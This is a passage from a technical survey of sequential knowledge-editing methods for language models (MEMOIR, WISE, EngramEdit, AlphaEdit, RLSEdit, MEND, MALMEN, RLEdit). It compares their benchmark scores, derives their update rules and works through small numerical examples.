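The longest comparison in the MEMOIR tests covers nearly all the ZsRE questions available for editing. Each cell gives the score after 7,000 edits and then after 15,000. The team reported no 15,000-edit scores for MEMIT.

| Method on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | 0.92 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.78 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
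| WISE | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.72 → 0.61 |
| GRACE | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.31 → 0.28 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.77 → 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every method was tested with a batch size of one. This puts AlphaEdit and MEMIT at a disadvantage, and their rows don't show how well they perform in batches. The MEMOIR team justifies the setting by saying that an operator wants each error corrected as soon as it appears. An operator who can wait and collect corrections has other options, such as batch editing.

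WISE had its own disadvantage on LLaMA-3, because Wang and colleagues cut its training from 70 steps per edit to 30 to save computation. They did the same for MEMOIR, but the cut seems to have hurt WISE more. After 100 edits, WISE's reliability was 0.62 on LLaMA-3, compared with 0.90 on LLaMA-2-7B in its designers' tests. MEMOIR's lead doesn't depend on the shorter training, because the lead was about as large on LLaMA-2-7B, where the WISE scores came from its designers. After 1,000 edits on that model, MEMOIR had a reliability of 0.97 and a generalization of 0.90, compared with 0.77 and 0.72 for WISE.

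Low scores on ZsRE also overstate the effect of editing. In the WISE tests, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B scored 0.36 and 0.39 on the edit questions before any editing. If LLaMA-3 starts from a similar level, WISE's 0.43 after 15,000 edits is little better than no editing, and GRACE's generalization score of about 0.3 may come mostly from answers the model already had.

### Wrong routing

A side memory protects unrelated prompts only if the router classifies them as unrelated. The near-perfect locality scores in these tables come from ZsRE's weak locality test, which uses unrelated questions such as "who gets the golden boot if its a tie".

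The MEMOIR paper includes a small, harder test on RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks how an edit affects connected facts. For example, one edit changes the country of the Academy Award for Best Picture from the United States to the Wassoulou Empire. The model should still correctly answer a question about an award that the same subject has won. After 100 edits to LLaMA-3, MEMOIR answered 59% of such questions correctly, AlphaEdit 46%, GRACE 10% and WISE 6%. Wang and colleagues do not report a score for the unedited model, so the size of the loss is unknown. With a perfect router, though, GRACE and WISE would have matched the unedited model. Since MEMOIR and AlphaEdit did so much better, GRACE and WISE were probably applying edits to questions about the edited subject but a different relation.

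With several side memories, the router can also fail by picking the wrong one. In WISE-Retrieve, the highest-scoring memory was the right one only about 60% of the time after 3,000 edits. Wang and colleagues suspect that ZsRE questions are so alike that a memory trained on some of them also responds strongly to questions whose edits are stored in a different memory.

To fix this, they replay some old edits while training a new memory and penalize the memory for scoring above α on them. This raised routing accuracy to nearly 88% and edit success by about 8%. The operator has to keep the old edits, but a list of questions and answers takes up little space.

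MEMOIR keeps its edits in a single memory, but it can still match a prompt to the wrong edit. It also computes its mask from an average over the whole prompt. If a user asks an edited question at the end of a long document, the document will dominate the average, and the mask may no longer resemble the stored one. The ZsRE tests use short standalone questions, so they can't show whether this happens.

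### Capacity and growing storage

After 3,000 edits, WISE's mean of reliability and generalization was about 0.57 with everything merged into one side memory and about 0.60 with several memories. When the researchers specified which memory to use for each prompt, reliability was 0.75 and generalization 0.70, nearly the same as at 2,000 edits. Adding memories therefore solves most of the capacity problem, but routing errors cancel most of the gain.

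Many of the remaining failures come close to the target answer. When asked who designed Lahti Town Hall, the edited model answered "Wime Kaurismäki" instead of the target, "Aki Kaurismäki". Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to incomplete fitting during training, which more training steps might correct.

MEMOIR's capacity is limited because its edits must share columns. Each edit uses 4,096 of 14,336 columns, so at most three edits could have columns entirely to themselves. Two unrelated masks share about 29% of their columns by chance, and after 15,000 edits an average column has been used in more than 4,000 of them. The edits survive because their combinations of columns differ. Reliability falls slowly, from 0.94 at 1,000 edits to 0.87 at 15,000, as one would expect when more edits share the same columns. Using fewer columns per edit reduces the overlap, but it leaves each edit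 fewer weights to learn with and makes the masks worse at recognizing rewordings.

WISE and MEMOIR both need little extra storage. A merged side memory adds 0.64% to the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B and about 3% to the time per query, however many edits it holds. WISE-Retrieve grows with each new memory and took about 7% longer per query after 3,000 edits. MEMOIR needs one extra matrix plus a mask for every edit, but each 14,336-bit mask takes less than 2 kilobytes, so 15,000 of them fit in about 27 megabytes. Editing time is a bigger drawback than storage. A thousand ZsRE edits took WISE about four hours on one GPU and MEMOIR about three.

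Undoing a single edit is harder than with a codebook, because a merged side memory stores all its edits in the same weights and has no separate entry to delete. An operator can still discard the whole side memory and get the original model back exactly, which weight editing doesn't allow unless someone has kept a copy. In MEMOIR, deleting an edit's mask should stop most recalls of that edit, although its traces stay in columns that other edits use.

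### EngramEdit: a memory that the model already has

WISE and MEMOIR attach a memory to a model trained without one, but some recent models come with a separate memory for short runs of tokens, called n-grams. At each position, the model looks up a stored vector for the last token, the last two tokens and so on, and combines these vectors with its ordinary computation. When the developers of DeepSeek's version, Engram, switched the memory off, the model lost much of its factual knowledge but kept most of its ability to work with information in the prompt. For this reason, *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts edits in this memory and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

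No router has to judge what a prompt is about, because the words themselves select the vectors. If each word is one token, "the sport of Michael Jordan" looks up "Jordan", "Michael Jordan" and "of Michael Jordan" at the last token of the name. Changing the vector for "Jordan" would affect many other people and a country, while a change to "of Michael Jordan" would be missed by a question that begins "Does Michael Jordan". EngramEdit deals with this in three steps:

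- It has the model write several rewordings of the fact, then finds by gradient descent one shift δ in the memory's output at the end of the subject's name that produces the new answer under all of them.
- It records in a matrix A which n-grams each rewording looks up, with one row per rewording, one column per n-gram, and a 1 wherever the rewording uses the n-gram.
- It solves for all the vector changes U in the batch together.

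The solution has a closed form:

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹ AᵀB

B holds the desired shifts, one row per rewording. Λ is a diagonal matrix of penalties, which are larger for short and common n-grams because those appear most often in unrelated prompts. This is the same kind of penalized joint fit that MEMIT uses, but applied to lookup vectors instead of a feed-forward matrix.

Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite, making 2,000 edits in sequential batches. On CounterFact, reliability was 99.5%, generalization was 97.0%, and locality was 85.2%, down from 86.8% before editing. MoEEdit, the next best method on generalization, reached 67.1%. On ZsRE, EngramEdit's reliability was 97.3% and its generalization 93.7%. Accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions fell from 41.6% to 38.3%.

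Reliability on ZsRE dropped to 57.4% when the researchers solved for each rewording separately instead of jointly. The method's main weakness is that, for about 2% of unseen rewordings, the model looked up none of the vectors changed for the fact. These cases accounted for half of all generalization failures.

Other questions about the edited subject may be a harder problem. The model looks up the same vector for "Michael Jordan" in "Michael Jordan was born in" as in the edited prompt, because the words that distinguish the two come after the name. EngramEdit limits the damage by penalizing changes to how the model continues "Michael Jordan is a", but CounterFact's locality prompts ask about other people, so they would miss most of the remaining damage. Cai and colleagues did not compare EngramEdit with WISE or MEMOIR, and it can't be used on the LLaMA and Mistral models on which those methods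 were tested, because those models have no n-gram memory to edit.

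## Null-space projection: changing weights without disturbing stored facts

WISE and MEMOIR protect a model's old answers by keeping edits out of its original weights. Null-space projection writes edits into those weights, as ROME and MEMIT do, but confines each change to directions that stored facts hardly use. A change that has no effect on a fact's key can't alter that fact's value, however large the change. If there are enough such directions, the edited model needs no router, codebook or special software. The best-known such method is AlphaEdit (Fang et al., ICLR 2025). On LLaMA3-8B, it does far better than MEMIT at 2,000 edits, but by 10,000 its success rate has fallen about two-thirds of the way to chance.

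### From a penalty to a constraint

MEMIT chooses its weight change Δ by minimizing the sum of two errors:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

V₁ holds the target values for the new keys K₁, V₀ holds the current values for the old keys K₀, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Fang and colleagues argue that earlier methods put more weight on fitting the new facts, so each update slightly distorts the old ones until the model breaks down.

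AlphaEdit drops the second error and requires that ΔK₀ = 0. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀, so the old outputs don't change. The matrices Δ that meet this condition make up the null space of K₀ (strictly, its left null space).

Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit estimates K₀ from a sample, and it uses 100,000 subject-relation-object facts picked at random from Wikipedia. These facts form the preservation set, which defines what an edit must not change.

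### Building the projector

For LLaMA3-8B, K₀ has 14,336 rows, one for each input of W, and 100,000 columns, one for each sampled fact. AlphaEdit works with the smaller square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same null space. It splits this matrix into

K₀K₀ᵀ = U Λ Uᵀ

The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, and Λ holds an eigenvalue for each. The eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all the preserved keys along that direction, so a value of zero means that no preserved key uses the direction at all. AlphaEdit keeps only the columns with zero eigenvalues, calls them Û, and forms the projector

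P = Û Ûᵀ

Multiplying a weight change Δ by P removes every part of it that would act on the preserved keys K₀, so ΔPK₀ = 0 for any Δ. P depends on the model and the sample but not on the edits, so it only has to be computed once for each edited layer.

Eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero in practice. With 100,000 keys in a space of 14,336 dimensions, some keys will normally have at least a small component in any given direction, so there is no exact null space. AlphaEdit therefore treats every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero.

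### The update

With ΔP in place of Δ, the objective for a sequence of edits is

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term fits the new facts, and the second keeps the change small. The third protects earlier edits, whose keys are in Kₚ, by penalizing changes to their outputs. Unlike the preservation set, earlier edits have only this soft protection, so a later edit can still override them.

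Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, and using the fact that P is symmetric and equal to its own square, gives an equation in R, the gaps V₁ − WK₁:

ΔP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I) = R K₁ᵀP

The change that AlphaEdit adds to W is therefore

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's sequential update from the first section, with P inserted and the identity matrix I in place of K₀K₀ᵀ. Fang and colleagues describe the change as one extra line of code, and it adds almost no running time. A batch of 100 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B took about 223 seconds with either method.

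For a single edit to an unedited model, AlphaEdit closes a fraction a/(1 + a) of the gap, where a = kᵀPk is the squared length of the part of the key that lies in the null space. MEMIT's fraction has the same form but a different a. If a new fact's key lies mostly in protected directions, the edit will close little of the gap.

### A worked example

Suppose W has two inputs and one output, and the preserved keys are (2, 0) and (0, 0.07). Then K₀K₀ᵀ has eigenvalues 4 and 0.0049. The second counts as zero because it is below 0.01, so P is the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 1. It blocks changes to the first weight and allows changes to the second.

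A new fact has the key (1, 1) and a gap of 1. Here kᵀP is (0, 1) and kᵀPk is 1, so the update is (0, 1) divided by 1 + 1, or (0, 0.5). This leaves the output for the first preserved key unchanged but moves the output for the second by 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035, because its direction was nearly but not completely unused. The new fact's output moves by 0.5, which closes half the gap. Given the same keys, MEMIT's formula would close 99.5% of the gap and move the two preserved outputs by about 0.002 and 0.07.

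Null-space projection can't add a new fact with the key (1, 0), because kᵀP is zero, which makes the update zero. MEMIT would close a fifth of the gap but would move the first preserved output by 0.4. A hard constraint prevents such an edit even when the operator would accept that change.

The null space can also run out of room. Suppose that after the first edit, a second fact to be edited has the key (3, 1) and a gap of −1. The null space has only one direction, and both keys have the same component along it. The formula gives an update of (0, −0.33), which closes a third of the new gap but pulls the first edit's output back from 0.5 to about 0.17. The null space of a full-size model has far more directions, but still a finite number.

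### Scores after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in 20 batches of 100. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality in percent.

| Model and method | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, unedited | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 37.0 / 36.3 / 31.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 34.6 / 31.3 / 18.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 91.1 / 32.6 |
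| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 | 26.3 / 25.8 / 27.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 94.9 / 90.2 / 30.4 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.8 / 96.0 / 28.3 |

AlphaEdit far outperforms MEMIT on LLaMA3-8B. MEMIT scores 65.7% on CounterFact, not far above the 50% that a broken model scores, while AlphaEdit has nearly perfect reliability and generalizes well. On GPT-J, MEMIT was already close to the maximum, and AlphaEdit mainly improved CounterFact locality, by 12 points. An average over models doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from LLaMA3-8B.

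Models could also still write readable text after being edited with AlphaEdit. Fang and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to place Lower Assam in Romania instead of India, along with 2,000 other edits, then had it continue a sentence about getting to Lower Assam. The model edited with MEMIT produced fragments about seas and the Mediterranean. The model edited with AlphaEdit wrote readable sentences about Romania, although it named Bari, an Italian city, as the capital.

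Some of AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT may come from its Kₚ term rather than the projection, because Fang and colleagues mostly ran the other methods from their original code, and the original MEMIT has no such term. They got better evidence that the projection itself helps by adding it to MEMIT and to two other methods that restrain weight changes, PRUNE and RECT. Editing scores rose by 28% on average.

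The comparison with GRACE is harder to interpret. On reworded ZsRE questions, GRACE scored 1.0% on LLaMA3-8B and AlphaEdit scored 91.1%. But the unedited model scored 36.3%, and a codebook that missed the rewordings should have scored about the same as that model. The 1.0% is therefore probably due more to the setup than to codebooks.

### What the guarantee covers

In theory AlphaEdit leaves preserved knowledge untouched, yet CounterFact locality on LLaMA3-8B fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The theorem is correct, but it applies to the keys in K₀ and their combinations, and many facts that a user would want to keep have keys that stick out of that space. For a single edit with key k, the output for any other key k′ moves by

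R × kᵀPk′ / (1 + kᵀPk)

This is zero only if the parts of the two keys inside the null space are at right angles. If Michael Jordan's and Kobe Bryant's keys overlap inside the null space, an edit to Jordan's sport still affects Bryant's. AlphaEdit's locality didn't fall on ZsRE, but ZsRE doesn't test such neighbors.

Fang and colleagues tested how much the sample matters by shrinking it to a tenth of its size. LLaMA3-8B's CounterFact locality dropped a further 11.8 points, to 56.1%, while reliability and generalization fell by about 4 points each. The smaller sample's 10,000 keys span at most 10,000 of the 14,336 dimensions, so edits confined to the remaining dimensions, at least 4,336 of them, would have left the sampled facts fully intact. Since locality still fell, the sample's coverage seems to matter more than how precisely the method protects the sampled facts.

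The protection is also approximate for the sampled facts themselves. Taken at face value, the cut-off of 0.01 implies a limit on how far all the preserved outputs can move together:

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ 0.01 × ‖ΔP‖²

In the worked example, the limit is 0.05 and the actual movement is 0.035. The same inequality holds for the sum of many updates because they all lie in the same space. The limit therefore grows with the total weight change, and a long sequence of edits can move the preserved outputs a good deal while staying within the limit. AlphaEdit also edits five layers of LLaMA3-8B, so it has MEMIT's problem of keys that drift between layers, while P still describes the unedited model.

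### The 2026 reproduction

Suresh and Hariharan reran the 2,000-edit tests in June 2026 with the published code. Their reliability, generalization and locality scores were within about two points of the originals on all three models (LLaMA3-8B, GPT-J and GPT2-XL) and both datasets. On CounterFact, for example, LLaMA3-8B scored 99.3% for reliability, 93.4% for generalization and 69.0% for locality. The rerun strongly confirms the original results, at least for the conditions that Fang and colleagues chose.

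Suresh and Hariharan got lower scores than Fang and colleagues on two measures of generated text. Fluency measures how varied the wording is and drops when a model repeats itself. Consistency measures how closely the model's text about an edited subject resembles Wikipedia's text about the new object. On LLaMA3-8B after editing, Fang and colleagues reported a fluency of 622 and a consistency of 32.4, while Suresh and Hariharan got 569 and 3.4.

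The unedited model also scored low in the same runs (569 and 3.6), so the low scores alone don't show that editing damaged the model. Suresh and Hariharan suspected the custom text-generation function in the published code, which may misalign prompts of different lengths in a batch. When they replaced it, the unedited model's consistency moved closer to the published value, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. They could not tell whether the code or the edits caused this, and they gave no scores for the setup with the replaced function. Incoherent text would be a serious problem because none of the standard edit scores would detect it.

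They also made 2,000 edits to five models that the original tests had not included. The CounterFact column again gives reliability, generalization and locality.

| Model | CounterFact, unedited | CounterFact, after AlphaEdit | ZsRE reliability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.3 / 17.0 / 85.1 | 91.7 / 87.0 / 60.0 | 29.9 → 88.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 / 13.6 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 90.9 / 66.5 | 32.7 → 92.9 |
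| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 / 18.8 / 84.0 | 99.8 / 88.8 / 80.0 | 40.9 → 96.8 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 46.4 / 45.0 / 54.5 | 48.9 / 50.0 / 49.7 | 2.2 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 12.8 / 16.6 / 86.1 | 45.3 / 48.2 / 55.2 | 10.9 → 0.4 |

Qwen2.5-3B had the best result of any model in either study, with near-perfect reliability, and lost only 4 points of locality. Phi-3 and Gemma-2 failed, probably for different reasons.

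Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer to a standard size before adding it to the model's running state. AlphaEdit computes its targets as if the output were added directly, so the change that reaches the rest of the model isn't the one it calculated. If the projection leaves the outputs for old facts exactly unchanged, they stay unchanged after rescaling, so this mismatch shouldn't weaken their protection, although Suresh and Hariharan think it does. The mismatch more likely interferes with fitting the new facts, with the damage building up from there.

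The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit. Before any editing, the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017 as the next word after "The capital of France is". Yet it wrote fluent and factually sensible text when prompted with only a subject. A test that can't separate Paris from Berlin in the unedited model doesn't measure which facts the model has stored, before or after an edit. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's fused weight matrices may cause the method to misidentify where facts are stored, but they did not test this, and the matrix that AlphaEdit changes is not one of the fused ones.

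### Beyond 2,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits and concluded from general-ability tasks that AlphaEdit is stable up to 3,000 edits and declines after about 5,000. Those figures fit LLaMA3-8B best, which kept most of its scores through 3,000 edits and fell steeply after 5,000. It declined at about the same point on added tests of reading, common sense and refusals (BoolQ, HellaSwag and XSTest). Llama3.2-3B lost most of its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after only 1,000 edits.

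The edit scores show a different pattern. Suresh and Hariharan measured them only at 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 edits, and these are the CounterFact reliability scores:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

All four models score at chance by 5,000 edits, and then GPT-J returns to 97.8%. Nothing in the method would restore thousands of lost edits. The 5,000-edit scores are also inconsistent with the task results, since LLaMA3-8B still did well on most general-ability tasks at that count. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. A fault in the 5,000-edit measurement seems at least as likely as a real recovery. These scores therefore don't establish where between 2,000 and 10,000 edits the decline begins.

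Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same endpoint for LLaMA3-8B in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, which makes that result more secure. Like Suresh and Hariharan, they made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, and they repeated the run with three random seeds. AlphaEdit's reliability was 66.8%, its generalization 58.3% and its locality 51.8%, compared with 69.4%, 60.8% and 52.9% in Suresh and Hariharan's test. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, AlphaEdit still had a reliability of 94.1% and a locality of 75.3%, so it does not fail at the same number of edits on every model. Batch size also matters. In MEMOIR's tests, which made edits one at a time, AlphaEdit scored close to zero after 7,000 edits.

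Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space fills up. This is plausible for LLaMA3-8B, where 10,000 edits have to share fewer than 14,336 directions, and crowded edits would overwrite one another as in the worked example. But Qwen2.5-7B received the same number of edits with little loss of reliability, so a shortage of directions may not be the whole explanation. The leak into preserved facts and the drift of keys between layers would also get worse with each batch, and no experiment has yet separated these causes.

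### RLSEdit: soft penalties instead of a hard limit

Wang, Lyu and their team, who are not the Wangs behind WISE and MEMOIR, think that a hard constraint is the wrong tool for long sequences. It protects only the directions that someone listed in advance, and listing more of them leaves less room for new facts. Their method, RLSEdit, goes back to penalties but applies them to the whole history of edits. After t batches, it chooses the matrix W that minimizes

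Σᵢ ‖WKᵢ − Vᵢ‖² + λ² ‖W − W₀‖² + μ² ‖WK₀ − V₀‖²

The sum runs over every batch so far, from 1 to t, and W₀ is the original matrix. The second term limits the total drift from the original weights, and the third limits the error on the preservation set. A larger λ or μ constrains the update more, which makes the new facts harder to fit.

Solving this from scratch after each batch would be slow. RLSEdit instead uses recursive least squares, a standard technique for revising a fit as data arrive. It keeps one matrix C and computes

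Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (Vₜ − Wₜ₋₁Kₜ) Kₜᵀ Cₜ

Cₜ = (λ²I + μ²K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + … + KₜKₜᵀ)⁻¹

Each new batch adds only a small term inside the inverse. An algebraic rule, the Woodbury identity, gives the new C from the old one:

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ − F (I + KₜᵀF)⁻¹ Fᵀ, where F = Cₜ₋₁Kₜ

For a batch of 100 edits with one key each, the matrix to invert is 100 by 100 instead of 14,336 by 14,336. The computation an update needs doesn't grow with the number of earlier edits. Wang and colleagues measured updates 1.37 to 1.79 times as fast as AlphaEdit's.

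If λ is 1 and μ grows without limit, the formula approaches AlphaEdit's update with an exact null space. At finite settings, no direction is completely blocked. In the worked example, with λ and μ both at 1, the key (1, 0) that AlphaEdit couldn't edit gets an update of (0.17, 0). This closes a sixth of the gap and moves the first preserved output by a third.

RLSEdit limits the change to the preservation set rather than guaranteeing zero change. Wang and colleagues prove that the disturbance is at most 1/μ times the square root of the sum of the squared gaps for all the edits. If the gaps are similar in size, the limit after 10,000 edits is ten times the limit after 100.

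These are their CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits, again with reliability, generalization and locality in each cell:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RLSEdit | 89.9 / 72.8 / 60.6 | 94.5 / 68.6 / 73.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 / 58.3 / 51.8 | 94.1 / 70.3 / 75.3 |
| MEMIT | 49.7 / 49.2 / 51.5 | 53.1 / 51.4 / 51.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.8 / 64.5 / 39.7 | 65.7 / 56.5 / 45.2 |

RLSEdit clearly outperforms AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B. On ZsRE with that model, its reliability was 81.2%, compared with 70.0% for AlphaEdit. Plain fine-tuning also beat AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B in reliability and generalization, but it damaged neighboring facts more. On Qwen2.5-7B, RLSEdit and AlphaEdit perform about equally, with AlphaEdit slightly better on generalization and locality. Wang and colleagues recommend tuning λ and μ for each new model with a small trial run, and AlphaEdit may not have had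 the benefit of similar tuning in these tests.

Without λ²I, RLSEdit's update differs from the version of MEMIT that keeps a record of earlier edits only in the weight on K₀K₀ᵀ. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0 on Qwen2.5-7B, so the method that scored 94.5% there has the same form as that version of MEMIT. On Llama-3-8B, a run with λ at 0 and a smaller μ still reached 87.0%. The paper says MEMIT was not designed for long sequences, which suggests that its table used the original MEMIT, without a record. If so, most of the gap between 50% and 90% comes from keeping a record of past edits and weighting old knowledge heavily enough. That agrees with Liu and colleagues' comparison of update rules with and without a record, and it makes the hard constraint look less essential than AlphaEdit's results suggested.

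RLSEdit still forgets older edits. After 10,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, its reliability was 71.2% on the first 500, 81.3% on the first 4,000, and 89.9% overall, which implies an average of about 96% on the last 6,000. The objective weights every edit equally, so it doesn't explain why the oldest do worst. A likely cause is that the stored keys go out of date. RLSEdit records each edit's keys when it makes the edit. Later edits make the keys drift, so it keeps protecting the outputs for keys that the model no longer produces.

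## Learned editors and running normalization

AlphaEdit and RLSEdit protect old knowledge by keeping a record of some of it, as sampled facts or as the keys of earlier edits. Another family of methods keeps no such record while editing. It calibrates each update to the stream of edits, on the view that models break down because the updates have the wrong size and share the wrong directions. Some of these methods train a second network, called a learned editor, to produce the updates. UltraEdit, the simplest method in this family, needs only a running mean and variance, and has been run for 2 million edits.

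### MEND and MALMEN

A learned editor starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix W is a product of two vectors:

∇W = g kᵀ

Here k is the key, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, Wk. In LLaMA3-8B the full gradient has nearly 59 million entries, far too many for a small network to process, but k and g together have only 18,432. MEND (2022) trains a small network to turn these two vectors into two new ones, whose product becomes the weight change. It trains the network on example edits, with a loss that favors the new answer and penalizes changes on unrelated prompts. Once trained, the network produces each edit in one pass, without a new optimization.

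MEND adds up the changes for several edits, so they can cancel one another. Suppose a matrix has one output, and two edits have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and need output shifts of 1 and −1. Applied alone, the changes (1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8) would each produce the required shift. Their sum is (0.4, −0.8), which produces shifts of only 0.4 and −0.4.

MALMEN (2024) instead uses least squares to find one change that comes as close as possible to producing every desired shift. In this example it would find (1, −2), which gives both shifts exactly if we ignore a small penalty on the size of the change. This lets MALMEN fit thousands of facts in a single update.

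### Why a trained editor goes stale

A sequence of updates is harder for both methods, because they train the editor on gradients from the original model. After some edits, the same fact produces a different gradient, and the same weight change has a different effect. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, put the usual limit at about 100 edits. (They are not the Li team that found most editing methods harmless for only a few dozen edits.)

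Li and colleagues tried retraining the editor as the model changed, but it helped little. After 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, MALMEN's reliability was 9.9% without retraining and 12.2% with it, while MEND's was zero in both cases. Each edit took 6 to 9 seconds including the retraining, so the new editors may have had too little training. Another possible reason is that an editor trained for one step at a time never learns to preserve earlier edits, even if it was trained recently.

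Staleness doesn't always ruin an editor. FEVER is a benchmark of claims that the model has to label true or false, and for editing tests a coin flip decides the target label. On FEVER with Llama-3-8B, MALMEN scored 0.01% in Li and colleagues' test but about 95% in two later 20,000-edit tests by other teams. The later tests used batches of 100 instead of 20 and needed half as many updates, which may partly explain the higher scores. FEVER is also an unusual test because unedited Llama-3 scores only 0.02%, far below what guessing between the two labels would give, so an edit probably teaches the model to answer with a label at all.

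### RLEdit: training on whole sequences

Li and colleagues designed RLEdit to train the editor on a model that changes as it edits. They describe the task in the terms of reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards. The agent is the editor, and the environment is the language model. The state consists of the current weights and the next fact, which the editor sees only through the gradient, and the action is the weight change Δ. The reward at step t is

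rₜ = −(Lₜ + Σᵢ μᵗ⁻ⁱ Lᵢ + η‖Δₜ‖²)

Lₜ is the loss on the current fact. One part penalizes the model for failing to give the new answer to a reworded prompt, and the other penalizes any difference between the edited and original models on an unrelated prompt. The sum is the memory term, which penalizes forgetting any of a fixed number of preceding facts. Because μ is below one, older facts count for less. If μ were 0.5, the most recent of these facts would have a weight of one half and the one before it a quarter. The final term is a regularization penalty that keeps each update small.

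In training, RLEdit edits the model with a whole sequence of facts and adds up the rewards, with a discount factor γ:

J = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

RLEdit adjusts the editor only after a full sequence of edits, then restores the original model and starts again with a new sequence. Although it is named after reinforcement learning, it involves no random trial and error. The editor's output is a fixed function of the gradient, and RLEdit improves the editor by following the derivative of the training objective J. The main difference from MEND and MALMEN is that RLEdit trains its editor on models that already contain the editor's earlier edits.

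Li and colleagues tested RLEdit with 8,000 edits in 400 batches of 20. The cells give reliability, generalization and locality on ZsRE in percent.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALMEN | 9.9 / 9.0 / 2.1 | 46.6 / 42.5 / 19.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MALMEN, retrained | 12.2 / 11.1 / 2.4 | 57.0 / 44.3 / 15.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 1.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 / 81.5 / 29.1 | 81.2 / 73.2 / 30.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
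| RLEdit | 89.4 / 87.3 / 44.8 | 84.4 / 79.8 / 37.2 | 71.1 / 67.4 / 27.4 |

On two of the models, RLEdit beats AlphaEdit narrowly in reliability and by more in locality. It is also the only method in the table that works on Mistral. It takes 0.22 seconds per edit, including the editor's training, compared with about 6 seconds for AlphaEdit. Its training method also improved two other editors in runs of 2,000 edits, raising MEND's scores by 23% on average and MALMEN's by 52%.

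The operator has to train a new editor for each model, using a set of facts with rewordings and unrelated prompts. Results also vary between teams, with one reporting 14.3% reliability for RLEdit on GPT-J after 20,000 FEVER edits and another reporting 97.3%. A learned editor's performance depends on how well it was trained, which makes it hard to compare fairly with methods that need no training.

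### A running mean and variance

MEND, MALMEN and RLEdit all rescale the gradient's two vectors before passing them to the editor. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call this step lifelong normalization and argue that the best long-sequence results depend on it. For each edit, the method joins k and g into one vector z and standardizes every entry:

z̃ = (z − m) / s

The mean m and standard deviation s cover all the edits so far, including the current batch. If the batch has n edits, with mean b and variance q, and brings the total to N, the update rules for each entry are

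δ = b − m

m ← m + (n/N) δ

S ← S + n q + ((N − n) n/N) δ²

S is the sum of squared deviations from the mean, and s² = S/(N − 1).

For example, if an entry has the values 1 and 3 in the first batch and 5 and 7 in the second, m and S are both 2 after the first batch. The second batch has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1, so δ is 4. The new mean is 2 + (2/4) × 4 = 4, and the new S is 2 + 2 × 1 + (2 × 2/4) × 16 = 20. Computing directly from all four values gives the same result, with squared deviations of 9, 1, 1 and 9. The standard deviation is √(20/3), or about 2.6, so 5 and 7 are normalized to 0.4 and 1.2. With the statistics from the first batch alone, they would have become 2.1 and 3.5.

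The method stores only m, S and N, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of edits. It can't recover any individual edit from these numbers, and it doesn't require information about future edits.

### UltraEdit: normalization without an editor

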